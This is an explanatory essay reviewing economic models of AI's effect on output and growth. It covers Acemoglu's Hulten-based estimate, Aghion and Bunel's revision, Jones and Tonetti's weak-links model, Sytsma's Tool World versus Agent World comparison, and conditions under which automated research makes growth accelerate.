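# Economic models of AI progress: rigour, simplification and usefulness for decisions

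## Economic models of AI progress and the decisions they are meant to inform

An economic model is a simplified description of an economy in equations, from which its author derives conclusions. Over the past decade economists have built a growing number of models to estimate how artificial intelligence will affect output, wages and the pace of technical progress, and governments and think tanks now cite the results when they argue for policies. The results vary widely. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), written by the economists who advise the US president, lists nine estimates in one table. The lowest is from Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to raise US output by a total of 0.9 to 1.6% over ten years. Over the same period, Goldman Sachs expects a 7% rise worldwide, and Aldasoro and colleagues, in a working paper for the Bank for International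 Settlements, expect 20 to 45% for the United States. The table also includes a 2001 model by Robin Hanson in which machines can do every human task and output grows by at least 45% a year.

The last two rows look similar but describe very different growth. A 45% gain spread over ten years is less than 4% a year, whereas growth of 45% every year makes an economy about forty times as large in a decade. Confusing levels with growth rates is common in this debate. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026), a commentary that puts the range of forecasts at 0.1 to 30 percentage points of extra growth a year, calls the gap between Acemoglu and the economist Anton Korinek 25-fold. That figure comes from dividing Korinek's 18% a year by Acemoglu's productivity gain of 0.71% over a decade. With both as annual rates, the gap is more than 200-fold.

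Much of the spread in the Council's table comes from different assumptions about what AI will be able to do. Every estimate except Hanson's assumes that AI will replace human labour only in part. The Council itself excludes artificial general intelligence (AI that can perform all the intellectual tasks a human can), which removes the explosive cases before any calculation starts. It also suggests that the 1.3% which AI investment added to US output, at an annual rate, in the first half of 2025 seems to rule out the lowest few estimates. This inference is weak because a data centre counts towards output in the year a company builds it, while the low estimates are mainly about what AI adds once firms use it. The analysis nonetheless became a chapter of the president's annual economic report, the White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

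### A small model and its vocabulary

Take an economy that makes a single good from capital (machines and buildings, $K$) and labour (workers, $L$). A production function is an equation giving the output $Y$ obtained from given inputs. A common one is

$$Y = A\,K^{0.35}L^{0.65}.$$

Here, 10% more capital raises output by about 3.4%, 10% more labour raises it by about 6.4%, and 10% more of both raises it by exactly 10%. The remaining term, $A$, is total factor productivity (TFP), or output per unit of all inputs combined. It represents technology and how well firms organise their work. Nobody observes TFP directly, so statisticians treat it as a remainder. For example, RAND, an American research organisation, splits growth in output per hour into better-qualified labour, more capital per worker, and TFP, which is whatever is left over.

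If the number of workers is fixed, each additional machine in this equation adds less output than the one before, so lasting growth in output per person has to come from $A$. Arguments about AI and growth therefore tend to focus on how much AI raises $A$, or on whether machines can replace $L$ altogether.

The exponent 0.35 is a conventional figure that matches the share of income going to owners of capital. Using it is an example of calibration, which means choosing a model's numbers from outside data or judgement without statistically estimating the whole model. Calibration works tolerably for capital's share, which economists have measured for decades, but much less well for the productivity of machines that do not yet exist.

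Explosive growth, the term for the top of the range, means that world output grows by 30% a year or more. *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a research agenda by Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, lists this threshold among the possible signs of a transformation and puts it at roughly ten times the average growth rate of the industrial age. At that rate, output doubles in under three years.

### Three families of model

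Task-based models start from the observation that AI takes over particular pieces of work rather than "labour" as a whole. Output comes from many tasks, each done by people or by machines. Joseph Zeira published the founding version in 1998, and Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, restate it compactly. People do a task until someone automates it, after which a unit of capital can do it instead. The exponent on capital, call it $\alpha$, then reflects the share of tasks that machines perform, and if technology improves at rate $g$, output per person grows in the long run at

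$$\frac{g}{1-\alpha}.$$

Raising $\alpha$ from a third to a half lifts growth from $1.5g$ to $2g$. But firms have been automating for two hundred years, and over most of the twentieth century neither US growth nor capital's share of income rose as Zeira's equation implies. Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo answered that people invent new tasks about as fast as machines take over old ones. Aghion and colleagues changed the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one task replaces another. When it is below 1, a scarce task that grows slowly limits total output however fast the other tasks improve. Such a task is called a bottleneck.

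In Zeira's version, $A$ rises for reasons outside the model. Models of automated research explain its rise with an idea production function, an equation giving the rate of technical progress from research effort and the existing stock of ideas. Research effort has always depended on the supply of people. If machines can do research, output funds more machines, which find more ideas, which raise output again. Aghion and colleagues also extended automation to this equation and showed that bottlenecks inside research can be enough to prevent explosive growth.

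The third family consists of large simulations that combine automation, research and investment in computing hardware in one model. These models are usually too complicated to solve on paper, and researchers run them on a computer under many different settings. They most resemble the integrated assessment models of climate economics, which join a technical model, in that case of the atmosphere, to an economic one. The main example for AI is GATE, from the research group Epoch AI.

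In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) reviewed the scattered literature and rewrote its models in common notation. They sort the models by whether AI enters the production of goods, the list of tasks or the production of technology, and conclude that sufficiently advanced AI would probably let capital copy and improve itself. They also warn that constant growth is "not a fact of nature". Output per person in the United States has grown at a nearly constant rate since 1820, but world growth has sped up over five centuries.

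In September 2025 the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) held a conference on transformative AI at Stanford, which produced a volume of sixteen papers. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek say in *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"* that they instructed contributors to assume that AI on the scale of a "country of geniuses in a data center" exists, and to think through what follows for their subject. The papers' conclusions therefore depend on that assumption, and a reader who doubts it can accept the derivations and still reject the forecasts.

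### Who uses the results, and for what

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) prepares the projections that the US Congress uses to assess tax and spending bills, and CBO (2026) includes wider use of generative AI among the factors that speed up productivity over the coming decade. The assumed effect is small. Fortune (2026) reports that CBO projects output in 2036 to be 1% higher than it would have been without AI. AEI, a Washington think tank, puts the same assumption at 0.1 percentage points a year, within total growth of 1.8%, and compares this with the 3.0% that the administration expects. According to Columbia Gorge News, Douglas Elmendorf, a former director of CBO, would assume a larger boost but doesn't think anybody can know.

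Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026), writing for the Brookings Institution, calculate that a once-in-a-generation productivity shock could cut the federal deficit by about 5% of GDP by 2036. CBO projects a deficit of 6.7% of GDP in that year, so the shock would remove most of it. Harris and colleagues then subtract what AI might cost the treasury through longer lives, displaced workers, lightly taxed capital income and higher interest rates, and find that these could offset more than half of the gain.

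Taxes raise a different problem, because governments collect much of their revenue from wages. In the NBER volume, Korinek and Lee Lockwood model a shift from taxing labour to taxing consumption, and later to taxing autonomous AI systems directly. Charles Jones, in the same volume, estimates that a society should probably spend more than 1% of GDP a year to reduce the risk that AI destroys it, with a baseline near 16%. Agrawal and colleagues present Jones's figure as a rigorous justification for substantial spending on safety, which amounts to a policy recommendation even though NBER's rules bar contributors from making such recommendations.

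Central banks need a view of future growth to set interest rates. Companies and governments must decide how much computing capacity to build before they know the demand for it, and regulators have to choose which AI systems to restrict and for how long. None of them can wait for economists to agree. AI Frontiers argues that whoever writes a budget, pension plan or tax code is likewise relying on a forecast, knowingly or not.

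### Tool World and Agent World

The question of what to restrict has produced an unusually explicit example of a model turned into advice. Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a report for RAND, estimates how much output an economy would give up by keeping AI as an assistant and never letting it act as an autonomous worker. In "Tool World" only people count as labour:

$$Y = K^{0.35}(A\,L)^{0.65}.$$

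In "Agent World" AI agents, numbering $N$, work alongside them, and each is worth $\omega$ human workers:

$$Y = K^{0.35}\left[A\,(L+\omega N)\right]^{0.65}.$$

The number of agents depends on the stock of computing hardware. Society spends a fixed share of output on hardware, whose price falls by 15% a year until it reaches 1% of its 2025 level. Starting at a "takeoff" date between 2026 and 2030, cheaper computing also raises the number of agents that each unit of hardware supports. Sytsma uses this to represent AI that copies and improves itself. In Tool World, AI also makes each human researcher 10 to 90% more productive, while in Agent World the agents do research themselves, each one worth between one and twenty people.

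Sytsma grades the model's inputs by how well supported they are, from "well-established" (capital's share, population growth) down to "pure speculation" (the takeoff date, the strength of self-replication). His range for the number of agents per unit of hardware, graded one step above the bottom, spans a factor of a thousand. He drew 1,000 random combinations of values from these ranges and ran the model with each from 2025 to 2045. Output grew by an average of 2.0% a year in Tool World and 5.8% in Agent World, where the median was 4.6%. Tool World came out ahead in about 2% of the runs, because the agents in those runs were few and not very good.

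In Sytsma's headline result, Agent World's economy ends up about 3.6 times as large as Tool World's. Sytsma writes that the 3.8-point difference in average growth compounds to this ratio, but over twenty years it compounds to little more than a doubling. The 3.6 figure is an average of final outcomes, pulled up by a minority of runs in which output explodes. Compounding the median growth rates instead makes Agent World's economy about 1.65 times as large, which is still a big difference but a much weaker reason to hurry.

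Sytsma derives a policy threshold from the growth rates by imagining a planner who dislikes risk. For each world, he computes the guaranteed sum that the planner would value as highly as the uncertain spread of outcomes, then calculates how large a non-economic benefit Tool World would need to match Agent World. This benefit ranges from 1.2 times current annual GDP for a very cautious planner to 2.8 times for one who hardly minds risk. The cautious planner's threshold is lower because so much of Agent World's advantage comes from a few extreme runs. Restricting AI is the better choice if the safety it provides is worth more than the threshold, which Sytsma considers fairly low for a policy that might prevent human extinction. He also values bringing the takeoff forward at roughly 5% of GDP per month, and infers that safety measures that delay it by about two years or more would cost more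 than the cautious planner's threshold.

The definitions make growth faster in Agent World than in Tool World, because population limits growth only in Tool World, and Sytsma himself calls the faster growth unsurprising. The size of the gap is less certain. It depends most on the number of agents per unit of hardware, for which he has no direct evidence. It is also extremely sensitive to how far AI researchers change the rate at which new ideas become harder to find. Changing that parameter by 0.01 shifts the growth gap by one to three points, and there are no data to show where in its range it belongs. If the growth gap persists after 2045, the threshold rises to between 2.4 and 7.7 times GDP. Because Sytsma assumes that the agents are safe, the catastrophe that would justify restriction happens in none of the thousand runs, so a regulator needs a separate estimate of it.

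Still, the exercise is useful to the regulator. Anyone could have said without a model that machines able to copy themselves would free growth from the limits of population. But it takes a calculation to find that the result depends more on agents per unit of hardware than on the takeoff date, or to express the case for restriction as a quantity that its supporters and opponents can both dispute. A survey of experts or a careful scenario might have given some of the same help with fewer strong assumptions, and with less risk that a minister would quote "3.6 times" as a measured figure. The question for this model and the others is therefore what formal modelling adds, compared with which alternative, and with what drawbacks.

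## From automated tasks to output: cost savings and bottlenecks

Acemoglu's estimate, the lowest in the Council's table, and several far higher ones all come from task-based models. The models differ in their assumptions about how many tasks AI will affect, how much it will save on each, and what happens when some tasks become very cheap and others don't. The last assumption hardly matters if the savings are small, because a simple multiplication is then enough, but it can matter more than anything else in the model if they are large.

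### Hulten's theorem and Acemoglu's estimate

The multiplication rests on a theorem by the economist Charles Hulten. Suppose that invoicing takes up 2% of GDP and a new tool makes it 10% cheaper. The economy can now produce what it did before with 0.2% fewer resources, and it can use the remainder elsewhere. In a competitive economy, the last pound spent on one activity earns about as much as the last pound spent on any other, so it makes little difference where the freed resources go. TFP therefore rises by about 0.2%. In general, for small changes,

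$$\text{TFP gain} \approx \text{affected tasks' share of GDP} \times \text{average cost saving}.$$

The theorem is attractive because an economist who uses it doesn't need to know how the tasks fit together.

In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, which first circulated in 2024, Acemoglu (2025) applied this formula to the coming decade. To estimate the GDP share, he started with the tasks that Eloundou and colleagues had rated as ones a large language model could speed up substantially, which make up 19.9% of GDP. Firms will not find it profitable to use AI for all of these tasks, so he multiplied that share by a profitable fraction taken from Svanberg and colleagues. They studied computer vision (software that interprets images) and found that adopting it would be profitable for US firms in only 23% of the tasks it could do. The result is 4.6% of GDP.

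Acemoglu estimated a 27% saving in labour costs by averaging the results of two studies. Noy and Zhang measured how much ChatGPT helped skilled professionals with typical tasks, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed customer-service staff as their firm gave them an AI assistant. Labour accounts for only about 53.5% of the cost of the exposed tasks, so the total cost of those tasks falls by 14.4%. Taking 14.4% of 4.6% gives a TFP gain of 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year.

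An earlier draft put labour's share at 57%, which produced the 0.71% that AI Frontiers compared with Korinek's forecast. The Council's figure for Acemoglu is higher, at 0.9 to 1.6%, because it refers to output, which also grows as firms respond to higher productivity by investing more.

### The same formula with other inputs

In *AI and Growth*, Aghion and Bunel (2024) kept Acemoglu's formula, reviewed the studies behind each factor, and estimated a gain about ten times as large as his.

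| Factor | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in tasks exposed to AI | 19.9% | 60% |
| Share of exposed tasks where AI pays | 23% | 50% |
| Saving in labour cost | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of the cost | 53.5% | 57% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |
| TFP gain per year, in percentage points | 0.07 | 0.68 |

The exposure figure accounts for the largest part of the gap. Aghion and Bunel took 60% from Pizzinelli and colleagues, who rated the abilities that jobs require, whereas Eloundou and colleagues rated tasks. The 60% figure is also a share of tasks, not GDP, so using it in the formula requires assuming that exposed tasks are not concentrated in a few sectors.

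Aghion and Bunel's change to the second factor is easier to defend. The 23% reflects costs at the time of the study, so using it for a ten-year forecast assumes that AI gets no cheaper. They assume instead that the cost of computing falls by 22% a year, in line with recent experience, which raises the profitable share to about 50% after a decade. If costs halved every year, the share would reach about 80%.

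To estimate labour savings, they added an experiment in which programmers gained 55.8%, which Acemoglu had left out because he considered the programming task too narrowly defined. They also used a 25% gain for customer-service staff, which those workers reached after a few months with the assistant. Both calculations treat productivity gains as cost savings, which overstates the savings somewhat. For example, a worker who handles 25% more chats per hour costs only 20% less per chat.

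Combining the lowest plausible values gives 0.07 points a year and combining the highest gives 1.24, so Acemoglu's estimate is at the bottom of the range. Aghion and Bunel also looked at earlier technologies, as a check that doesn't depend on the formula. US labour productivity growth rose by 0.8 points a year during the computer and internet wave of 1996 to 2007, and growth in Europe rose by 1.3 points during electrification in the 1920s. Next to these figures, 0.68 looks unremarkable, but the comparison depends on AI resembling electricity or the internet, and much of the debate is about whether it will.

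### Which inputs have aged

Three of Acemoglu's four factors depend on what AI could do, and what it cost, in 2023 and 2024. The labour savings look the most dated, because they were measured on people doing their usual work with help from a chatbot. Since then, developers have built agents that carry out long tasks on their own. METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete with a 50% success rate, estimates 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and about twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Where an agent does the whole job, the saving could approach the full cost of the labour, minus what the firm spends on computing and on checking the result.

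The exposure ratings are also out of date, because the raters had the language models of 2023 in mind. The 23% figure is out of date too, and it was never about language models. Only labour's share of costs is unaffected by better AI, at least until firms automate enough to change it.

Newer inputs would therefore raise the estimate, probably by a lot, though it's hard to say how much. METR's tasks are mostly self-contained software work, and a system that can finish one in a test may save a firm much less in ordinary use than the test suggests. Whether national productivity statistics since 2024 show any gain is a separate question.

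### Where the multiplication fails

Even with better inputs, the formula can fail when tasks become much cheaper, because it holds each task's share of GDP at its starting value when those shares would change. Suppose AI could do all human work at no cost. The first three factors would each be 100%, so the product would be labour's share of costs, about 53.5%. But an economy in which machines do everything has no such limit, because it can keep adding machines.

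New tasks cause a different problem. A task that nobody performs yet has no share of GDP, so it adds nothing to the estimate, however valuable it later becomes. The same is true of new products that AI might make possible and, more importantly, of faster research. Aghion and Bunel say their estimate may be a lower bound because it leaves out the automation of ideas. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critical essay, objects that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's macroeconomic effects as a whole but excludes the most important channels. This is a fair criticism of how people have used the 0.66% figure, but it doesn't undermine the calculation as an answer to the narrower question of how much an economy gains if AI makes a modest number of existing tasks somewhat cheaper.

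### When tasks become free

For large changes, the model has to specify how easily one task replaces another. The usual choice is a production function with a constant elasticity of substitution $s$. Spread the economy's tasks evenly along a line from 0 to 1 and let $y_i$ be the amount of task $i$ that gets done. Output is then

$$Y=\left(\int_0^1 y_i^{\frac{s-1}{s}}\,di\right)^{\frac{s}{s-1}}.$$

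When $s$ is below 1, the inner exponent is negative, so a huge amount of one task contributes a term close to zero. A tiny amount contributes a very large term, which lowers total output and creates a bottleneck.

Start with $L$ workers spread evenly over all tasks, each producing one unit, so that $Y=L$. Now let machines do a share $b$ of the tasks for free and in unlimited quantity. The terms for those tasks drop to zero. The workers who used to do them move to the remaining tasks, each of which now gets $L/(1-b)$ workers. Substituting this into the equation shows that output per worker has risen by the factor

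$$(1-b)^{-\frac{1}{1-s}}.$$

This factor is the product of two effects. Moving workers multiplies output by $1/(1-b)$, since each remaining task now has more hands. The abundance of the automated tasks multiplies it again, by $(1-b)^{-s/(1-s)}$. With half of all tasks automated, the results are:

| Elasticity $s$ | Gain from moving workers | Gain from abundant tasks | Total gain in output per worker |
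|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 times | 1.2 times | 2.4 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times | 4 times |
| 0.9 | 2 times | 512 times | 1,024 times |

At $s=0.2$, having unlimited quantities of half the tasks adds little to output by itself, and most of the benefit comes from freeing people to do the other half. At $s=0.9$, firms can largely substitute abundant tasks for scarce ones, so output rises a thousandfold even though people still do half the tasks. The gain grows without limit as $s$ approaches 1.

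A version of the formula for partial savings shows when all this starts to matter. If tasks that make up a share $b$ of costs become $a$ times as productive, without becoming free, output rises by the factor

$$\left[1-b+b\,a^{-(1-s)}\right]^{-\frac{1}{1-s}}.$$

With Acemoglu's inputs, this gives a gain of 0.68% at $s=0.2$ and 0.71% at $s=0.9$, against 0.66% from Hulten's formula. Aghion and Bunel's inputs give between 7.5% and 8.0%, against 6.8%. The elasticity therefore has little effect on either estimate, and the debate among economists about bottlenecks has little bearing on them. But when half of all tasks become free, the choice of $s$ changes the result by a factor of more than 400.

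### Jones and Tonetti on weak links

In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) build a projection around this effect, which they call "weak links". They set the elasticity between tasks at 0.3, based partly on studies of how easily capital replaces labour, which mostly find values between 0.3 and 0.7. Those studies should give an upper bound, because a firm that buys more machines can also give them new tasks, which makes capital and labour look more interchangeable than the tasks themselves are. If half of all tasks became free, output would rise by a factor of 2.7 at an elasticity of 0.3 and by a factor of 10 at 0.7.

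They also cite as evidence that the share of US business income paid to owners of computers and related technology has fallen from about 4.3% to 3.0% since 2000, even though computing power has grown enormously. An elasticity below 1 would produce this pattern, because the price of a task that becomes abundant would fall faster than its quantity grows.

Jones and Tonetti calculate that making every software task infinitely productive would raise GDP by less than 1% at their elasticity, since software accounts for about 2% of GDP. Doing the same for all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of GDP, would add only 18%. The 18% figure assumes that the displaced workers stay idle. If they moved to the remaining human tasks and were as productive there, the same equation would give a gain of about 48%. In this exercise, therefore, how well office workers can retrain as electricians or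 nurses matters more than the infinite supply of cognitive work.

To project growth, Jones and Tonetti need to know how quickly tasks have been automated in the past. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list tasks that each sector has always had to perform, such as tilling soil or attaching tyres, and to estimate how far machines had taken over each one in different years. By these estimates, the automated share of tasks in private business as a whole rose from a third in 1950 to 81% in 2023. In a typical year, machines took over about 2% of the tasks that people still did.

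From this they infer that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. On this estimate, most past productivity growth came from moving tasks from slowly improving people to rapidly improving machines. If automation had stopped in 1950 and machines had improved only at the tasks they already did, at least 87% of the TFP growth since then would not have happened.

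Their simulations extend this process and also let automation speed up research. In one simulation, machines keep improving at the rate seen across private business. Growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is just 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. In the other, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and reaches 9.6% by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless people must always do some essential tasks.

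In the slower simulation, Jones and Tonetti compared a version in which 3% of tasks stay with people forever with one in which machines eventually do everything. The paths are indistinguishable for 75 years, after which growth falls towards 0.5% in the first version and explodes in the second. Past data therefore can't settle which version is right. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, adds that weak links may bring some dangers forward even as they delay the benefits, since an attacker needs to break only one link, such as the financial system.

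### How firm the slow path is

The estimate of past automation is the least secure part of this work. When Jones and Tonetti halve the automation rate obtained from ChatGPT, the minimum gap between machine and human improvement falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, which removes most of the evidence for their account of past growth. The results are less sensitive to the elasticity. With an elasticity of 0.1, freezing automation in 1950 would still have eliminated at least 57% of TFP growth.

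The numbers have also changed between drafts. In the January 2026 version, Jones and Tonetti put income in 2060 at 19% above its earlier trend, and they warned that the use of ChatGPT was the weak link in their results. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blog post written after a talk by Jones, reports that by July the fastest scenario had growth reaching 13% by 2040, and the elasticity was 0.2. Acceleration under the private-business assumptions has remained slow in the revisions so far, but a planner should not rely on the exact percentages.

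A less visible assumption is that automation happens smoothly. In the model, a firm automates a task as soon as a machine becomes as cheap as a person, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gains come later, as the machine improves. This seems reasonable for tractors and spreadsheets. But when an AI system first becomes able to do a job reliably, it might already cost a tenth as much as a person, and the economy would then gain immediately. Jones and Tonetti acknowledge that abrupt automation brings an initial jump in productivity, but their simulations don't include such jumps.

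### Fast growth from partial automation

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes most of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to how seriously they take bottlenecks. But someone can accept bottlenecks and still expect very fast growth for a while. *Full Automation is Unlikely and Unnecessary for Explosive Growth*, an essay based on a longer paper, argues this using a 2023 model by Tom Davidson, in which larger AI training runs let machines do more tasks. The author accepts that people will keep doing some work. Laws may require a human. For example, state bar associations threatened a start-up with criminal charges when it planned to use GPT-4 in court. Customers may also prefer a human, as when expensive buildings employ doormen although automatic doors are common.

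The author therefore caps the share of tasks that AI can ever do and runs the model again. Automation proceeds as before until it reaches the cap, then stops permanently.

| Highest share of tasks AI can do | Peak growth of world output per year | Period of growth above 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 85% | from 2037 onwards |
| 80% | 44% | 2038–2052 |
| 60% | 23% | 2038–2048 |
| 40% | 12% | 2044–2049 |
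| 20% | 6% | none |

In every row except the first, the remaining human tasks eventually pull growth back down, as Jones and Tonetti would expect. Before then, an economy that can automate at most 80% of its tasks grows by more than 30% a year, the threshold for explosive growth. An economy that can automate at most 60% stays below that threshold but still grows faster than any large economy ever has. The author also tried a version in which some tasks need far more computing power than others. Even when half of all tasks needed up to a billion times more, growth still reached 37% a year at its peak, and it first passed 10% about four decades before machines could do every task.

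The formula for free tasks helps reconcile this with the slow path. At an elasticity of 0.3, automating 80% of tasks raises output per worker about tenfold. Bottlenecks limit the size of that rise, but its speed depends on how long automation takes. A tenfold rise means growth of about 26% a year if it is spread over ten years, and less than 5% if it is spread over fifty. In Davidson's model, AI takes over tasks within a few years of the necessary training runs, whereas Jones and Tonetti assume that firms automate at historical rates, or at the rate of the computer industry. Most of the disagreement is about this pace, and an elasticity estimated from past data can't resolve it.

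The percentages are not directly comparable, because the essay counts automation from zero today, while Jones and Tonetti find that machines already do 81% of the tasks on their list. The essay's 80% ceiling is therefore roughly four-fifths of the work that people do now.

Bayesian Investor argues that the elasticity stops mattering once the scarce tasks no longer involve human labour. He expects robots to do general work as well as a typical person by about 2030 and growth to reach at least 30% by 2040. He also notes that the data behind Jones and Tonetti's automation rates end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from general-purpose AI.

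The point about the data is good and weakens any forecast that simply extends the historical rate. The claim about the elasticity is too strong. If energy or raw materials became the scarce input, a low elasticity would hold output back just as it does when labour is scarce. But the scarce input could then grow faster, because people can build power stations much faster than they can raise and train a new generation of workers. Bayesian Investor himself expects limits such as energy to remain after 2030. On the main question, he agrees with Jones and Tonetti more than their forecasts suggest, since Jones and Tonetti's model also produces explosive growth once machines do every task. They disagree about when that will happen, and his date depends on progress in robotics that nobody has yet demonstrated.

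### Whether work divides into tasks

All these calculations start from a list of tasks that people or machines can do one at a time. Philip Trammell, Korinek's co-author on the 2023 review, objects that work does not divide up this way.

Suppose an employee discusses a contract with a client on a video call and then writes an email to confirm the terms. A task list counts these as two separate tasks, and AI might be able to write the email but not hold the call. Yet the email depends on what the client said, how firmly they said it and what the employee chose not to promise. To have the AI write it, the employee has to explain all this and then check the draft, which may take longer than writing the email unaided.

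The objection suggests that the estimates above could be too high or too low. Acemoglu, like Aghion and Bunel, multiplies the share of exposed tasks by savings measured in a few settings where AI helped. If many exposed tasks are more like the email, tied to work that people still do, the savings will be smaller than this calculation implies.

The error reverses when AI can do the whole sequence. If the same system holds the call and writes the email, nobody has to brief it or check one step before starting the next. Automating the call then saves the cost of both the call and the handover, which the task list omits. A forecaster who extrapolates from disappointing results with partial automation would miss this gain and could underestimate how quickly output rises once AI can do the last few steps.

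Firms can also reorganise work so that a human step disappears. When emails cost almost nothing to write and answer, a company may settle by email what it used to discuss on calls. An economist who fixed the list of tasks in advance would see the call as a bottleneck, even though the firm no longer needed it. Jones and Tonetti allow for some of this, because in their model people can invent new procedures for an old task, as when farmers replaced the ox and plough with a tractor. But the task itself always remains necessary in their model. Also, an elasticity estimated while firms organised work around people may be too low for firms that organise it around machines.

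## Automated research and the condition for accelerating growth

In the task models, most of the gain comes from machines doing existing work more cheaply. If machines also do research, they can help improve themselves, and growth may speed up without more people. Whether it does depends mainly on how quickly research gets harder as technology advances.

### The idea production function

Charles Jones published the standard version in 1995. If $A$ is the level of technology, $\dot A$ the amount it rises in a year and $R$ research effort, then

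$$\frac{\dot A}{A}=c\,R^{\lambda}A^{-\beta},$$

where $c$ is a constant. The exponent $\lambda$ measures how well research runs in parallel. At $\lambda=1$, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. At $\lambda=0.5$ it raises the rate by only 41%, because researchers duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results. The exponent $\beta$ measures how fast ideas get harder to find. At $\beta=0.5$, each doubling of technology cuts the growth that a given research effort produces by 29%.

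As long as people do the research, $R$ grows at whatever pace society adds researchers. Growth in $A$ then settles at the rate where the extra effort just offsets the extra difficulty:

$$\text{growth of }A=\frac{\lambda}{\beta}\times\text{growth of }R.$$

The ratio of $\lambda$ to $\beta$ can therefore be estimated from historical growth rates. Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb did this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). Describing their result in an interview with Epoch AI, Philip Trammell said that research effort had to grow about three times as fast as productivity over the last century. The ratio for the economy as a whole is therefore about a third.

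### When research effort rises with technology

Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and that $A$ measures how efficiently software uses them. Doubling $A$ halves the computing each AI researcher needs, so the same chips can run twice as many. Research effort then rises in proportion to technology, and the equation becomes

$$\frac{\dot A}{A}=c\,A^{\lambda-\beta}.$$

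If $\lambda$ exceeds $\beta$, growth gets faster as technology improves. If $\lambda$ is smaller, growth fades, even though machines do all the research. With growth starting at a rate $g_0$, a positive surplus $\lambda-\beta$ makes technology infinite after

$$\frac{1}{(\lambda-\beta)\,g_0}\ \text{years}.$$

Economists call this a singularity. No real quantity becomes infinite, so some limit missing from the equation must have taken effect by that date. The table shows what happens when growth starts at 30% a year, compounded continuously.

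| Surplus $\lambda-\beta$ | Growth rate after 5 years | Technology after 5 years | Time until blow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 120% | 16 times | about 7 years |
| 0.1 | 35% | 5.1 times | about 33 years |
| 0 | 30% | 4.5 times | never |
| −0.1 | 26% | 4.0 times | never |
| −0.5 | 17% | 3.1 times | never |

The surplus is a small difference between two poorly measured numbers. If an economist puts $\lambda$ at 0.6 and $\beta$ at 0.5, each give or take 0.2, the surplus could be anywhere between −0.3 and 0.5, which covers nearly the whole table. Past growth rates only partly help, because they can be used to estimate the ratio of $\lambda$ to $\beta$ but not the difference. A ratio of 1.2 means that growth accelerates, but the blow-up takes 20 years if $\lambda$ is 1 and 67 years if $\lambda$ is 0.3.

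Technology can improve quickly even when the surplus is negative. At a surplus of −0.1, it improves about a thousandfold in 33 years, by which time growth has halved to 15%. For someone planning five years ahead, the starting growth rate matters more than whether the surplus is positive or negative, unless the surplus is large.

### Several loops at once

With the ratio of a third that Bloom and colleagues found, automating research would not by itself lead to runaway growth. But the single equation leaves out two ways that progress can speed up further progress. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, a 2026 working paper by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, including Anton Korinek, adds both. In the technological loop, progress in one field helps research in others, as when better software helps engineers design chips that can run more software research. In the economic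 loop, higher output pays for more research.

A made-up example with two fields, software and chips, shows how feedback loops that are too weak to accelerate growth separately can do so together. Suppose a 1% rise in either field's level of technology raises the amount that field improves per year by 0.8%. Yearly improvement then rises more slowly than the level of technology, so each field's growth rate falls. Now suppose a 1% rise in one field also raises yearly improvement in the other by 0.3%. When both technologies rise by 1%, yearly improvement in each rises by 1.1%, so growth accelerates.

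When there are many fields, Davidson and colleagues arrange these percentages in a matrix and calculate its dominant eigenvalue, which corresponds to the 1.1 in the example. Growth is explosive if the eigenvalue exceeds 1, that is, if the technological and economic loops together overcome the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

In a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress, growth reaches a singularity within six years when machines do all software research and 5% of research in other sectors. Bottlenecks don't overturn this result if automation of the remaining tasks advances fast enough. The six-year figure assumes that machines already do all software research, which no laboratory claims, so it isn't a forecast for 2032. The 5% figure suggests that someone who watches only AI laboratories could miss part of what drives explosive growth, because modest automation in other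 sectors adds to the feedback loops.

In *We Won't be Missed*, a chapter of the NBER volume, Restrepo (2025) also assumes that machines can do all the scientific work that growth depends on. He finds no singularity, because technology in his model grows at a rate set by the growth of computing power. Growth can therefore continue even if the population shrinks.

The difference arises because Restrepo assumes that computing power follows a path set outside the model and that the computing needed for each kind of work eventually settles at a fixed amount. Better technology therefore cannot increase the supply of computing power or keep reducing the amount that AI researchers need. Computing power takes the place of people in the formula for human research.

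Both conclusions follow from their assumptions, and the disagreement is over which feedbacks exist. For the next few years, the evidence on the economic loop favours Davidson and colleagues, since AI companies already spend their growing revenue and investment on more chips. Restrepo's assumption that efficiency stops improving may well be right in the very long run, but a singularity within six years would happen before then.

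### Measuring the feedback

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to measure how strong the feedback is now. "Recursive self-improvement" can mean anything from AI contributing to its own development to AI fully automating it. They chose a narrower test, "self-sustaining acceleration", in which progress speeds up even when the number of researchers and the amount of computing stay fixed. Full automation doesn't guarantee this acceleration, although the mathematician I. J. Good assumed it would when he wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would unquestionably set off an intelligence explosion.

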